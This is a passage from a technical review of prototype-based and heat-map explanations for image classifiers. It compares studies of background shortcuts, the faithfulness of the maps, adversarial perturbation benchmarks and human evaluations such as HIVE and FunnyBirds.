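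*Diverse by Design* (2026) measures the fraction of each annotated part that a prototype highlights. If a beak has 300 pixels and 240 of them are highlighted, the overlap is 80 per cent. Because the overlap is relative to the part's size, small parts count as much as wings. A prototype matches a part once the overlap passes a threshold. The score does not penalise highlighting outside the part, so a prototype that covers the beak and a good deal of water still counts as a match. A separate training penalty discourages background activation, but it requires a foreground mask.

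### The 2025 comparison

Schlinge and colleagues trained ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net with the same ResNet-50 backbone and a 7 by 7 grid. Besides the CUB birds, they used pictures of 196 car models and of ten kinds of animal from the NICO collection. They also used AwA2, where the task is to predict 49 visible attributes, such as stripes, from pictures of 50 kinds of animal. They split NICO by colour so that backgrounds differed between training and test pictures. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

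| Model | Birds | Cars | NICO | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2 | 82.6 | 90.0 | 43.9 |
| ProtoPNet, pruned | 69.1 | 81.8 | 90.2 | 40.6 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3 | 83.3 | 89.9 | 46.3 |
| PIP-Net | 74.0 | 85.8 | 91.4 | 62.4 |

Only the bird photographs come with object outlines, so the comparison reports overlap scores only for birds. Schlinge and colleagues also cropped those photographs to the bird, which left less background for a prototype to fall on.

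A significant portion of ProtoPool's highlighted area lay on the background, even though it had the smallest object overlap, which would make its prototypes look the most focused. In every model, the highlighted pixels off the bird were on average about as intense as those on it, although Schlinge and colleagues point out that keeping only the top 5 per cent evens out such differences.

ProtoPool shares its prototypes between classes, and Schlinge and colleagues suggest that this works better for cars than for birds. Many cars have similar tyres, which a prototype can represent with simple colours and shapes, while the features that bird species share are more complex. This can't be the whole explanation, because ProtoPool's example maps for cars also fell heavily on the background. A shared prototype has to match something common to several species, and their habitat may be the easiest thing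 to match. But PIP-Net also shares prototypes, and its example maps focused more on the background for NICO and AwA2, while ProtoPool's focused more on the animals in those datasets.

All the models reached about 90 per cent accuracy on NICO, and Schlinge and colleagues conclude that the change of background caused no significant loss. The results table alone can't support that conclusion, because it doesn't include accuracy on test pictures with familiar backgrounds or a global pooling model. A backbone pre-trained on ImageNet can also easily tell ten kinds of animal apart. PIP-Net was the most accurate model on NICO, although its example maps highlighted a lot of background. Its lead is small and a few example maps are weak evidence, but they give no sign that prototypes on the animal improved accuracy when backgrounds changed.

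These models were also less accurate than the published ones, by roughly 5 to 10 per cent on birds and cars. Schlinge and colleagues used shorter prototype vectors for ProtoPNet and ProtoPool, and a much coarser grid for PIP-Net (7 by 7 instead of 28 by 28). Better-trained versions might have cleaner prototypes.

### Why pruning leaves background prototypes in place

Chen and colleagues added a pruning step to ProtoPNet to remove background prototypes. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues inspected ProtoPNet's prototypes and found many that contributed little. Of the ten prototypes for the western grebe, a water bird, five showed the neck. The red-breasted merganser had two showing the neck and two showing the background, and some repeats came from the same training image. ProtoTree had fewer duplicates and fewer background patches than ProtoPNet, but its prototypes were hard to relate to particular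 species.

In the 2025 comparison, pruning removed about 108 of ProtoPNet's 2,000 bird prototypes and hardly changed the overlap with the background. Schlinge and colleagues conclude that the prototypes mix object and background, so they can't be sorted into good and bad ones.

The pruning rule may be another reason, because it keeps a prototype if the patches closest to it clearly belong to one class, regardless of where those patches lie. It removes a prototype for plain sky, which matches many species, but keeps one for the kind of water where only grebes swim, although that is also a background cue. On NICO, where such cues matter most, pruning removed none of the 50 prototypes.

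### Whether a prototype keeps to one part

A prototype can lie on the bird in every picture but mark the beak in one and the tail in another. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, proposed two scores for how reliably a prototype marks the same body part. They draw a box of 72 by 72 pixels around the prototype's best match and record which of the 15 body parts annotated in the CUB photographs lie inside. A prototype is consistent if one particular part lies inside the box in at least 80 per cent of the test pictures of its species, and the consistency score is the share of prototypes that are consistent. The stability score is the share of pictures in which adding random noise leaves the recorded parts unchanged.

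Each prototype's box covers about a tenth of the image and can contain several body parts, so the consistency test is fairly lenient. A prototype on open water fails the test because its box contains no body part. The same prototype can still get a perfect stability score, because its box is empty before and after the noise is added.

Huang and colleagues computed both scores for five existing models and their own, each with five backbones. The table gives the range across backbones, in per cent. Deformable ProtoPNet and TesNet derive from ProtoPNet.

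| Model | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0–21.5 | 19.8–28.9 | 68.7–73.2 |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1–31.6 | 53.8–60.4 | 78.0–80.2 |
| ProtoPool | 32.4–48.5 | 55.3–62.7 | 78.4–82.0 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9–61.4 | 53.5–64.7 | 77.9–83.3 |
| TesNet | 46.8–63.1 | 58.2–67.5 | 81.4–84.8 |
| Huang and colleagues' model | 56.5–72.0 | 63.5–72.1 | 82.5–86.5 |

Even with its best backbone, more than two thirds of ProtoPNet's prototypes failed the consistency test. Huang and colleagues note that, for a given backbone, more accurate models usually have more consistent prototypes. This pattern does not hold across backbones, since ProtoPNet was most consistent with VGG19 and ResNet-152, the two backbones with which it was least accurate.

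Huang and colleagues attribute part of the inconsistency to competition between prototypes of different species. The chipping sparrow and the field sparrow have almost the same wing, but training penalises a chipping sparrow prototype for matching a field sparrow, so the prototype can't just represent the wing. The same pressure could push prototypes towards the background when two similar species live in different places, though Huang and colleagues did not test this. In their model, each prototype counts only towards its own species. With ResNet-34, this change raised consistency from 52.9 to 67.5 per cent, and aligning the network's deep layers with its more local early layers raised it to 70.6. The largest gain, from 15.1 per cent for the original ProtoPNet to 52.9, came earlier from a different similarity measure, an extra training term that keeps prototypes distinct, and other settings.

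Schlinge and colleagues also found that prototypes had low consistency with single parts, though PIP-Net scored slightly higher than the others. Their score is harder to interpret than Huang and colleagues'. They compute how often each part falls inside the prototype's box, then average over the parts. If the average includes parts that the prototype never covers, a perfect beak detector would score about 7 per cent on a bird with 15 parts.

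Nauta and colleagues, who introduced PIP-Net, reported that its prototypes do correspond to annotated parts. They measured only the ten training patches closest to each prototype, while Schlinge and colleagues used the whole test set, so the two results are compatible. A prototype can match the same part in its ten closest patches but different parts in other images.

To measure something closer to stability, Schlinge and colleagues slightly changed the brightness, colour and sharpness of each test image and added noise. They then recorded how many grid cells the best match moved and how much its similarity changed.

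| Model | Movement, birds (cells) | Movement, NICO (cells) | Change in similarity, birds (%) | Change in similarity, NICO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 1.20 | 1.83 | 16.9 | 58.6 |
| ProtoPool | 2.64 | 1.43 | 49.3 | 51.7 |
| PIP-Net | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

PIP-Net is by far the steadiest. As with the prototype on open water, this is no evidence that its matches lie on the animal.

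### Location is not influence

A prototype on the background hardly affects the label if its weight is small. A water prototype with a similarity of 4 and a weight of 0.05 adds 0.2 points to the class score, while a beak prototype with a similarity of 2 and a weight of 1 adds 2. Schlinge and colleagues computed their location scores for the five prototypes with the highest similarity in each picture, whatever their weights, so the water prototype would rank ahead of the beak. In an average bird picture, 1,348 of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes reached at least a tenth of the highest similarity, but each species had only about 14 weights that were not close to zero. Some of the top five may therefore add little or nothing to the score of the predicted species.

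The opposite error is also possible. Because receptive fields are wide, a prototype whose best match lies on the beak can respond partly to the water around it. When Schlinge and colleagues added faint noise outside the highlighted box, the similarity changed by an average of 3.7 per cent in ProtoPNet, 44 per cent in ProtoPool and 0.03 per cent in PIP-Net. Replacing the background, or altering it to mislead the model, is a much harsher test than adding faint noise.

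ProtoMask (Meinert, Schlinge and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using a general-purpose segmentation model to divide the photograph into regions before the network processes it. The backbone turns each region's rectangular crop into a single vector, which ProtoMask compares with its prototypes. A match on the bird's head then can't depend on water elsewhere in the picture. With one segmentation model, ProtoMask reached 73.0 per cent on full bird photographs, against 63.5 for a ProtoPNet with the same backbone, but with another it reached only 60.1. Some regions may show only water, and a prototype can still match those.

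### Comparing prototypes with class activation maps

An averaging classifier has no prototypes to locate, and Huang and colleagues leave both scores blank for it in their table. The nearest equivalent is to check how well its class activation map, or another heat map, fits the object. Zhou and colleagues did this with bounding boxes, and *AIM* measured the share of a heat map's intensity that fell on the bird.

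Such figures are not comparable with a prototype model's background overlap. A class activation map combines all the features, weighted for the class, whereas a prototype map shows one pattern without its weight. The share of intensity also covers the whole map, while background overlap uses only the strongest 5 per cent.

The measured contribution of the background depends heavily on the method, as the distant gull from the calculation of local class scores shows. The bird's four cells each scored 12 for "gull" and the 45 background cells each scored 0.5, so the background supplies 22.5 of the 70.5 points, or 32 per cent. But the strongest 5 per cent of the grid is two or three cells, all of them on the bird, so the background overlap of the same map would be zero.

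A fairer comparison would use contributions to the class score in both designs. For a prototype model, this would mean multiplying each similarity by its weight and finding the share of the total that comes from matches outside the outline. The same could be done with an averaging classifier's local class scores, though negative scores complicate the sum. Both calculations would still attribute a cell on the bird entirely to the bird, even if it also carries information about the water.

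## Whether heat maps and part maps show what the model used

Both designs can map the evidence for a label, and both kinds of map can exactly reproduce the model's final calculation. But that calculation uses a 7 by 7 grid, while the user looks at pixels. Researchers therefore test the maps' faithfulness by changing pixels and checking whether the model's output changes as the map implies. ProtoPNet's maps have done badly in several of these tests. On artificial birds with removable parts, they scored well below the heat maps of an ordinary ResNet-50, and BagNet's heat maps scored highest.

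### Drawing the maps

A class activation map shows the local class scores of one class, enlarged to the size of the picture. It requires a network that ends in averaging and a single linear layer. Grad-CAM, a method from 2017, extends the idea to other networks. It starts from gradients, which measure how fast the class score S(c) changes when the k-th number in cell i changes slightly. The mean gradient over the grid gives one weight for each k,

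a(c,k) = [∂S(c)/∂x(1,k) + … + ∂S(c)/∂x(49,k)] / 49,

and the map's value in cell i is

G(c,i) = max(0, a(c,1)·x(i,1) + a(c,2)·x(i,2) + …).

In ResNet-50, each of these gradients equals w(c,k)/49. Grad-CAM therefore returns the local class score without the constant b(c), divided by 49, with negative values set to zero. The two maps look similar, except that Grad-CAM doesn't show cells that lower the class score. In VGG16, the fully connected layers give each cell its own weights, so the gradients differ between cells and their mean is only an approximation.

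Software then stretches the map to the size of the picture and gives the strongest cell the brightest colour, so faint cells disappear. In the example of the distant gull, each background cell would get about 4 per cent of full brightness, so the background would look empty even though it supplied almost a third of the score.

ProtoPNet's map starts from one prototype's 49 similarities, one for each cell. Bicubic interpolation, which fits smooth curves through known values, fills in the pixels between the cells. This adds fine contours that the network never computed, and *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* warns that non-experts may take them for measurements of single pixels. The box must contain about 2,500 pixels, so it is always larger than the matching cell, which spans 1,024. If two distant cells match almost equally well, the box can stretch across much of the picture, even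 though only the best-matching cell counts towards the score.

The calculation doesn't use the box's position either. According to the same paper, swapping the rows and columns of the grid would break the link between each cell and the pixels beneath it. ProtoPNet would return the same label, because the maximum doesn't depend on position, but a box at the top right would move to the bottom left. An averaging classifier would also return the same label, and its heat map would be wrong in the same way.

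### Changing only the pixels outside the box

Sacha and colleagues built a benchmark to measure how much a prototype depends on pixels outside its box. For each test photograph of a bird, they take the prototype with the highest similarity and draw a box around the strongest 10 per cent of its enlarged map. An adversarial attack then changes only the pixels outside the box, in 40 small steps, to lower that similarity. If the prototype depended only on pixels inside the box, the attack would have no effect.

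Sacha and colleagues measure four effects. The location change is 1 minus the overlap of the old and new boxes, where overlap is their shared area divided by their combined area. The activation change is the relative fall in the prototype's highest similarity. The rank change is how many more prototypes of other species now have a higher similarity. The fourth effect is the loss of accuracy. The table gives results with a ResNet-34 backbone, averaged over three training runs, before and after a correction they propose.

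| Model | Location change (%) | Activation change (%) | Rank change | Accuracy, original (%) | Accuracy, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0 | 23.7 | 13.5 | 76.4 | 68.2 |
| ProtoPNet, corrected | 8.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 76.5 | 74.0 |
| TesNet | 16.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 81.6 | 75.8 |
| TesNet, corrected | 9.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 82.6 | 81.5 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8 | 11.2 | 4.5 | 80.8 | 76.0 |
| ProtoPool, corrected | 30.0 | 8.4 | 4.1 | 81.2 | 77.4 |
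| ProtoTree | 27.7 | 6.5 | 12.7 | 82.5 | 70.4 |
| ProtoTree, corrected | 20.7 | 1.7 | 6.2 | 82.9 | 78.0 |

Pixels outside the box affected the prototypes of every model, and the attack weakened ProtoPNet's prototypes the most. But with a VGG16 backbone, ProtoPNet's activation changed by only 7.0 per cent, which Sacha and colleagues attribute to VGG's narrower receptive field.

The activation column exaggerates the differences between models because the models measure similarity in different ways. ProtoPNet's similarity changes very steeply close to an exact match. If the squared distance grows from 0.01 to 0.03, similarity falls from 4.6 to 3.5, a drop of 23 per cent. TesNet projects each cell's vector onto the prototype, and this measure has no such steep region. Sacha and colleagues think the projection makes TesNet robust, since removing TesNet's special training terms hardly changed the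 results. Some of TesNet's lead may just reflect the similarity scale, but it also had the smallest changes in location and rank, where the scale matters much less.

The benchmark doesn't measure dependence on the background. The area outside a box on the beak includes the rest of the bird, so a fall in similarity shows only that the box leaves out some of the evidence. The loss of accuracy is even harder to interpret, because other prototypes may properly depend on the wings and tail, which the attack can also change. The attack also finds the most harmful change within its limits, and ordinary photographs rarely contain such changes.

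The correction combines an alignment term with masking augmentation. The network processes each training picture twice, the second time with everything outside the prototype's region masked, and the alignment term penalises differences between the two similarity maps. This lengthens training by about 40 per cent. Masking augmentation covers random rectangles with grey or noise in half of the training pictures.

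Each component alone gave mixed results. On birds, the alignment term alone, at its highest weight, made ProtoPNet's explanations much steadier, reducing the activation change to 2.9 per cent. It didn't make the labels steadier, as accuracy under attack was 66.5 per cent, slightly below the uncorrected model's. Masking augmentation alone raised accuracy under attack to 77.0 per cent, higher than with both components. On cars, masking alone had no effect, but both components together raised accuracy under attack from 78.1 to 86.4 per cent. A designer would therefore have to test the combination on each new dataset.

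### Similar features from dissimilar patches

Even a correctly placed box is misleading if the model's measure of similarity differs from the user's. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argue that ProtoPNet's explanations make sense only if the network rates two patches as similar exactly when a person would. They designed one experiment to show that the network can rate patches as similar when a person would not, and another to show the reverse.

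In the first, they took a correctly classified bird image in which the head matched a head prototype. They changed pixels in the relevant patches by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, too little for people to see, to raise the prototype's similarity at the bird's stomach and lower it at the head. The network then matched the head prototype to the stomach, with a higher similarity than it had given the real head, and still predicted the right species. The paper reports this for three backbones with selected examples, so it shows that the failure is possible but not how often it happens without an attack.

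In the second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the pictures of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEGs and trained ProtoPNet on the mixture. This is closer to ordinary use, because such a mixture could arise by accident when a dataset combines pictures from several sources. At test time, they compared the compressed and original versions of the same photograph. The two look almost identical to a person, but similarity to the best-matching prototype dropped sharply on the original, and accuracy also fell.

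ProtoPNet had learned to use compression as a shortcut. Its explanation still showed a patch of bird next to a similar patch of bird, with no sign that compression mattered. A map of locations can't show a cue that is spread over the whole picture. Hoffmann and colleagues present their results as a call for caution, not a case against prototypes. They also report that adversarial training and data augmentation make the matches more robust but reduce accuracy somewhat.

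A map also doesn't show which property of a patch produced the match. A prototype of a pelican's head could respond to the white neck, the orange beak or the beak's shape. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Nauta, Jutte and colleagues, 2020) measures the importance of each property by altering a photograph's hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture, one at a time, and subtracting the new similarity at the same location from the original. If the similarity is 4.0 in the original, 3.9 after changing the hue and 2.5 after smoothing the texture, hue has an importance of 0.1 and texture 1.5.

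In one of their examples, a green, dotted prototype of the spotted catbird matched a patch of a different colour. A user would probably have taken the prototype to mean "green", but the scores attributed the match to texture, contrast and shape. The scores depend on how strongly each edit changes the picture, which is also a problem for the cue-weakening tests of Burgert and colleagues. Still, they give information that a box leaves out.

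### How far information travels between regions

In most backbones used for prototype models, each cell's receptive field covers the whole picture, so *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* argues that a prototype responds to the entire image and not to the part in the box. The paper proposes PixPNet, a prototype model with small receptive fields. To make its map, PixPNet spreads each similarity over the full receptive field of its cell instead of stretching the grid of similarities to the size of the image.

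This argument identifies which pixels could influence a match but doesn't measure how much they do. Karjauv's object cells mostly kept their class when the background was covered, and in Sacha and colleagues' benchmark a targeted attack lowered even ProtoPNet's similarity by only 24 per cent on birds and 28 per cent on cars. "The entire image" is therefore an upper limit on what influences a typical match. The receptive field limit is useful for PixPNet because it rules out most of the picture, but it rules out nothing for a backbone whose receptive field covers the full image.

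In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) measured how much information spreads from one part of an object to another. They divided each bird into parts with PDiscoFormer's masks and averaged a transformer's features under each mask. They then trained a linear layer on each part's features to predict annotated attributes such as bill shape or wing colour. Part specificity is the precision of these predictions from the correct part minus the precision from the other parts, where perfect precision is 1. If a wing's features described only the wing, they would predict the bill poorly, and specificity would be high.

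Some of the bill's attributes can be predicted from the wing, because their colours are often correlated. To account for this, Aniraj and colleagues repeated the measurement with early masking, which prevents any exchange of information between parts. DINOv3 is the successor to DINOv2, and MAE is a transformer trained to fill in missing image patches. The face pictures come from CelebA, a large dataset with annotated attributes.

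| Backbone | Birds, late masking | Birds, early masking | Faces, late masking | Faces, early masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |

With DINOv3 and late masking, the wrong part of a bird predicted an attribute almost as well as the right one, with a difference of 0.019. If a map of such a model marks the bill, the evidence may still have come from elsewhere. Early masking had the clearest effect on faces, where it multiplied specificity by about 4 (MAE) to 15 (DINOv2). The paper describes the increase on birds as about threefold, but only DINOv3 reached that. All the backbones were transformers, so the figures may not apply to the convolutional networks that most prototype models use.

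On chest X-rays, Aniraj and colleagues checked whether the part that best predicted a finding overlapped at all with the area radiologists had outlined for it. For RAD-DINO, it did in 53 per cent of cases with late masking and 62 per cent with early masking. A two-stage model trained for the task reached 76 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for a single-stage one. Another two-stage version with the same strict separation but a different training signal reached only 56 per cent, so separation alone doesn't explain the gain.

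Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, traced how a cue spreads as a picture passes through the layers. They paired each picture with a version from which they had removed a cue, such as the misleading background in Waterbirds. At each layer in turn, they replaced the features at the cue's location with those from the cue-free version and let the network finish. They scored the result as

W = (score with the cue − score after replacement) / (score with the cue − score without the cue).

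Suppose removing the water from a photograph lowers the "gull" score from 9 to 6. If replacing the water's features at an early layer also lowers the score to 6, W is 1, and the water's influence is still confined to its own location. If the same replacement at a late layer lowers the score only to 8.7, W is 0.1.

On Waterbirds, W fell to a low value and stayed there in 91 per cent of the pairs for ResNet-50 and 93 per cent for a vision transformer. The drop typically came about 60 per cent of the way through the network. Wang and Lu included only pairs in which removing the background cue clearly lowered the class score, which may be why these figures look worse than Karjauv's results on ordinary photographs.

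The paper's subtitle says that classifiers keep using cues after their removal. "Removal" here means that Wang and Lu remove the cue from the network's internal features but leave it in the original photograph. Removing it from the photograph gives the cue-free score by definition.

The ResNet-50 result is more worrying for class activation maps. Because the class score is the mean of the local scores, W at the final grid equals the share of the cue's effect that lies in the cue's own cells. With a W of 0.1, the other 90 per cent of the water's effect would lie in the bird's cells, and the map would show it on the bird. In transformers, part of the fall in W is automatic, because many of them take the label from a separate summary vector, so replacing the patch vectors at the very end can't change the label.

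### Looking for a cue that nobody has named

So far, the researchers knew which region or cue to test. A developer who wants to find an unexpected shortcut doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this situation for global models. ("Post hoc" explanations are computed for a finished model that has no built-in explanation.)

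They trained models to rely on a chosen shortcut by adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class. The pictures were hand and knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They counted a model as relying on the shortcut if adding it to pictures of other classes made the model assign more than 85 per cent of them to the class that had it in training. A normal model did this with fewer than 10 per cent.

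They tested four methods that use gradients to score each pixel, including SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, but not Grad-CAM. They also tested a method that measures dependence on concepts supplied by the user, and one that ranks training pictures by their influence on a prediction. Three comparisons measured whether the explanations would help:

- If the user knows the cue and has a picture that contains it, does the explanation single it out?
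- If no available picture contains the cue, do the explanations of the faulty model differ from those of a normal one?
- If a normal model receives a picture with the cue, does the explanation wrongly implicate it?

The pixel-scoring methods could confirm a known, visible cue such as the tag. They did less well with the blurred background, and they sometimes pointed to a cue the model didn't use. When the cue was unknown, none of the methods could reliably detect the faulty model. This is partly unavoidable, since a heat map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. Adebayo and colleagues advise users to compute the map for a picture that contains the suspected cue and for the class tied to it, so the user must suspect the cue first.

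Their measure for pixel maps scores how alike two images look, so it could miss a small difference that a careful user would notice. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different measure, which can compare all types of explanation in the same situation. According to its subtitle, some post hoc explanations may be effective, so the negative result may depend partly on the choice of measure.

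Prototype models could have an advantage here, though Adebayo and colleagues didn't test any. A user can look through a class's prototypes, which are patches of training pictures, without needing a test picture that contains the cue. A hospital tag among them would stand out. But the JPEG experiment suggests that the prototypes wouldn't reveal a cue such as compression or blur.

### Covering parts and deleting them

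An occlusion test covers a region of the image and measures how that particular edit changes the output, so it avoids the question of how to read a map. But the edit also adds something, usually a grey or black shape unlike anything in the training images. The score can therefore change because information is missing or because the mask itself resembles something, as when a mask on an empty web made cells switch to "garden spider".

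A tester can reduce the problem by using several fill colours, placing the same mask elsewhere, or removing the object with an image generator, but none of these guarantees a natural picture. Training the network on masked pictures makes the masks familiar, but the results then apply to the newly trained network rather than the original.

Covering one region at a time also misses backup evidence. If either the beak or the wings are enough to identify a gull, covering only one has no effect, but covering both changes the label. The network may therefore have used a region even if covering it has no effect.

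*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids unfamiliar masks by using computer-generated birds. Each of its 50 invented species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings on a neutral body. The software can render the same bird without its beak, leaving no grey patch. Half of the training pictures went through a step that randomly removed parts, so the networks were also trained on incomplete birds. Any species that fitted the remaining parts counted as a correct answer.

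This setup allows a direct comparison of the two designs. Hesse and colleagues convert every explanation into an importance score for each part. For heat maps, they add up the values within the part. For ProtoPNet, they give the area inside each box the prototype's similarity times its weight, and the area outside it zero. They then calculate three scores between 0 and 1:

- Completeness is high if the parts marked as important are enough to keep the label, if deleting them changes it, and if the explanation leaves out irrelevant parts.
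- Correctness compares the ranking of the parts in the explanation with the ranking of the actual score losses when each part is deleted. It equals (1 + r)/2, where r is the mean rank correlation, so 0.5 means no relation.
- Contrastivity is high if explanations for two different species mark the parts that belong to each, and guessing would give about 0.5.

| Model and explanation | Accuracy | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean of the three |
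|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, own heat map | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| VGG16, Grad-CAM | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| ProtoPNet, own prototypes | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

ProtoPNet's boxes usually included the important parts, and its completeness was about the same as ResNet-50's with Grad-CAM, but the boxes also included many irrelevant parts. Its correctness was only 0.24, which corresponds to a rank correlation of −0.52, so deleting the parts with the highest importance in the explanation tended to matter least. Its contrastivity was no better than guessing.

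The conversion may be unfair to ProtoPNet, since a box that covers several parts can't rank them well. Hesse and colleagues themselves warn against direct comparison of different types of explanation. Yet a user who looks at the boxes has the same difficulty. In a separate check of 1,000 boxes, 18.5 per cent contained four or five of the five parts and 26.3 per cent touched none. Only 510 showed a part that also appeared in the matching prototype. (The neutral body doesn't count as a part, so a box that touches none may still lie on the bird.)

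Grad-CAM did worse on ResNet-50 than on VGG16, although it matches the local class scores exactly in ResNet-50 and only approximates them in VGG16. Matching the scores on the grid exactly evidently doesn't guarantee that a map shows which parts of the image the model used. BagNet did better than ResNet-50. It has the same averaging step, but each of its scores depends on a patch only 33 pixels wide. This fits the view that mixing between grid cells causes much of the problem, although ResNet-50's coarse grid and the small size of the parts may also contribute.

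FunnyBirds can't show whether maps reveal background shortcuts. Its backgrounds are random and carry no information about the species, and deleting a background object almost never lowered the class score noticeably in any model in the table. The correctness scores also assume that the network handles each part separately, which Hesse and colleagues acknowledge may be false for a real network.

### How much of a built-in map belongs to the computation

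Supporters of prototype models reply that these models' explanations are part of how they make predictions, while a post hoc method only estimates an explanation. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* defends this view but also criticises the usual maps.

The reply is correct for every step after the feature grid, because anyone with ProtoPNet's similarities and weights can recompute the class score exactly. A display of only the few strongest matches is incomplete, but each number in it is part of the calculation.

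But an averaging classifier has the same property, because its class score is exactly the mean of its local class scores. A class activation map is therefore no more of an estimate than ProtoPNet's similarity map. The reply does apply to methods such as SmoothGrad, which try to trace a score back to single pixels, and to Grad-CAM on a network like VGG16. ProtoPNet also compares the image with specific training patches, which a class activation map doesn't do.

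In both designs, the map is guaranteed to show what the model used only at the level of the grid. Enlarging the map and drawing the box are display choices that don't affect the label, and the training patch shown for a prototype is produced the same way. BagNet and PixPNet limit the receptive field, which extends the guarantee to an image region of known size. Early masking extends the guarantee to the region the model keeps, for a given mask, but the rest of the picture can still influence the choice of mask.

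## Whether people can spot the failures

In the main experiment comparing heat maps with prototypes, participants believed more than half of the wrong bird predictions, whichever kind of explanation they saw. No study seems to have tested whether people find a background shortcut more easily in a part-based classifier than in a global one.

### Predicting, judging and diagnosing

Suppose a classifier labels a crow over the sea as a gull because of the water. Researchers could ask participants to predict the label, judge whether it is correct, or name the cue that led to it. Only the last task directly measures whether people can diagnose a background failure.

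People can do well on the other two tasks without understanding the classifier. Someone who knows birds can judge whether the answer is right by looking at the crow, and someone who assumes that a good classifier is always right will predict most of its answers. A participant who can tell that "gull" is wrong may still blame the crow's shape instead of the water.

### Heat maps and prototypes on the same tasks

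*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested both kinds of explanation on the same tasks. It recruited 50 people for each of 19 studies through Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. On average, participants rated their knowledge of machine learning between having heard of it and knowing the basics. They saw Grad-CAM heat maps of a standard convolutional network, BagNet's own heat maps, or the prototypes of ProtoPNet or ProtoTree.

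In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that it was right. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four classes and picked the class they thought was right, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. When the explanations were heat maps, participants also picked the class they thought the model had chosen. Kim and colleagues hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

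The table gives the results for bird photographs, in per cent.

| | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed the prediction, model right | 72.4 | 75.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| Believed the prediction, model wrong | 67.2 | 57.6 | 53.6 | 62.8 |
| Picked the right class, model right | 71.2 | 45.6 | 54.5 | 33.8 |
| Picked the right class, model wrong | 26.4 | 32.0 | not tested | not tested |
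| Picked the model's choice, model right | 69.2 | 50.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Picked the model's choice, model wrong | 53.6 | 30.0 | not tested | not tested |

Participants believed right predictions only slightly more often than wrong ones with Grad-CAM (5 points) and ProtoTree (3 points). The difference was larger with ProtoPNet (20 points) and BagNet (18 points). The ProtoPNet result is the study's best evidence for prototypes, but it is modest. Individual participants varied widely, and ProtoPNet users still believed more than half of the wrong predictions.

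On the distinction task, people did much better with Grad-CAM than with ProtoPNet, at least when the model was right. When the model was wrong, people using Grad-CAM maps identified its choice 53.6 per cent of the time, but they found the right class at a rate close to chance. The maps seem to have helped people see which class the model favoured, but not whether that class was correct. Kim and colleagues tested prototypes on this task only with correct predictions, so ProtoPNet's 54.5 per cent doesn't show whether prototypes help people spot errors.

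BagNet's result shows that a faithful heat map may help people very little. The model's heat maps did best in the previous section's computational tests, and it always chooses the class with the strongest map. Yet participants identified that class in only about half of the cases where the model was right, apparently because the maps for the leading classes looked alike.

On ImageNet photographs, where only Grad-CAM and BagNet were tested, participants believed 55.2 per cent of the wrong predictions with Grad-CAM and 64.4 per cent with BagNet. Telling them what the picture showed slightly lowered their scores on the distinction task.

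Participants' confidence in a prediction had almost no correlation with how well the Grad-CAM map fitted the object, so a map that fell largely on the background did little to make people suspicious. However, Kim and colleagues didn't plant any background cue, and such maps may have been rare.

Kim and colleagues also asked people to rate how similar each prototype looked to the patch it matched. For ProtoTree, the correlation between these ratings and the model's own scores was 0.06, so people and the model hardly agreed. For ProtoPNet, they compared ranks, where a negative correlation would mean agreement, and found −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other. Because neither figure is statistically significant, they conclude that there is a gap between human and model judgments of similarity. But the reported p-values correspond to only ten data points, too few to detect anything but a very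 strong correlation, so the ProtoPNet result is better read as inconclusive.

Participants still liked having explanations, even though the explanations had left them believing many wrong answers. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 points more accurate in low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate in high-risk ones. ResNets and DenseNets lost less accuracy than that when Chen and colleagues added prototypes, so people would apparently accept this loss to have prototypes.

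### What people make of prototypes

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticise HIVE because it asked for fine-grained ratings of vague concepts, hid the similarity scores the model uses, and showed prototypes as rectangles. In one of their examples, the similarity map lay on the background, but ProtoPNet's rectangle also included part of the object, which would hide the model's reliance on the background. Instead of a rectangle, they outlined the area where the map exceeded 70 per cent.

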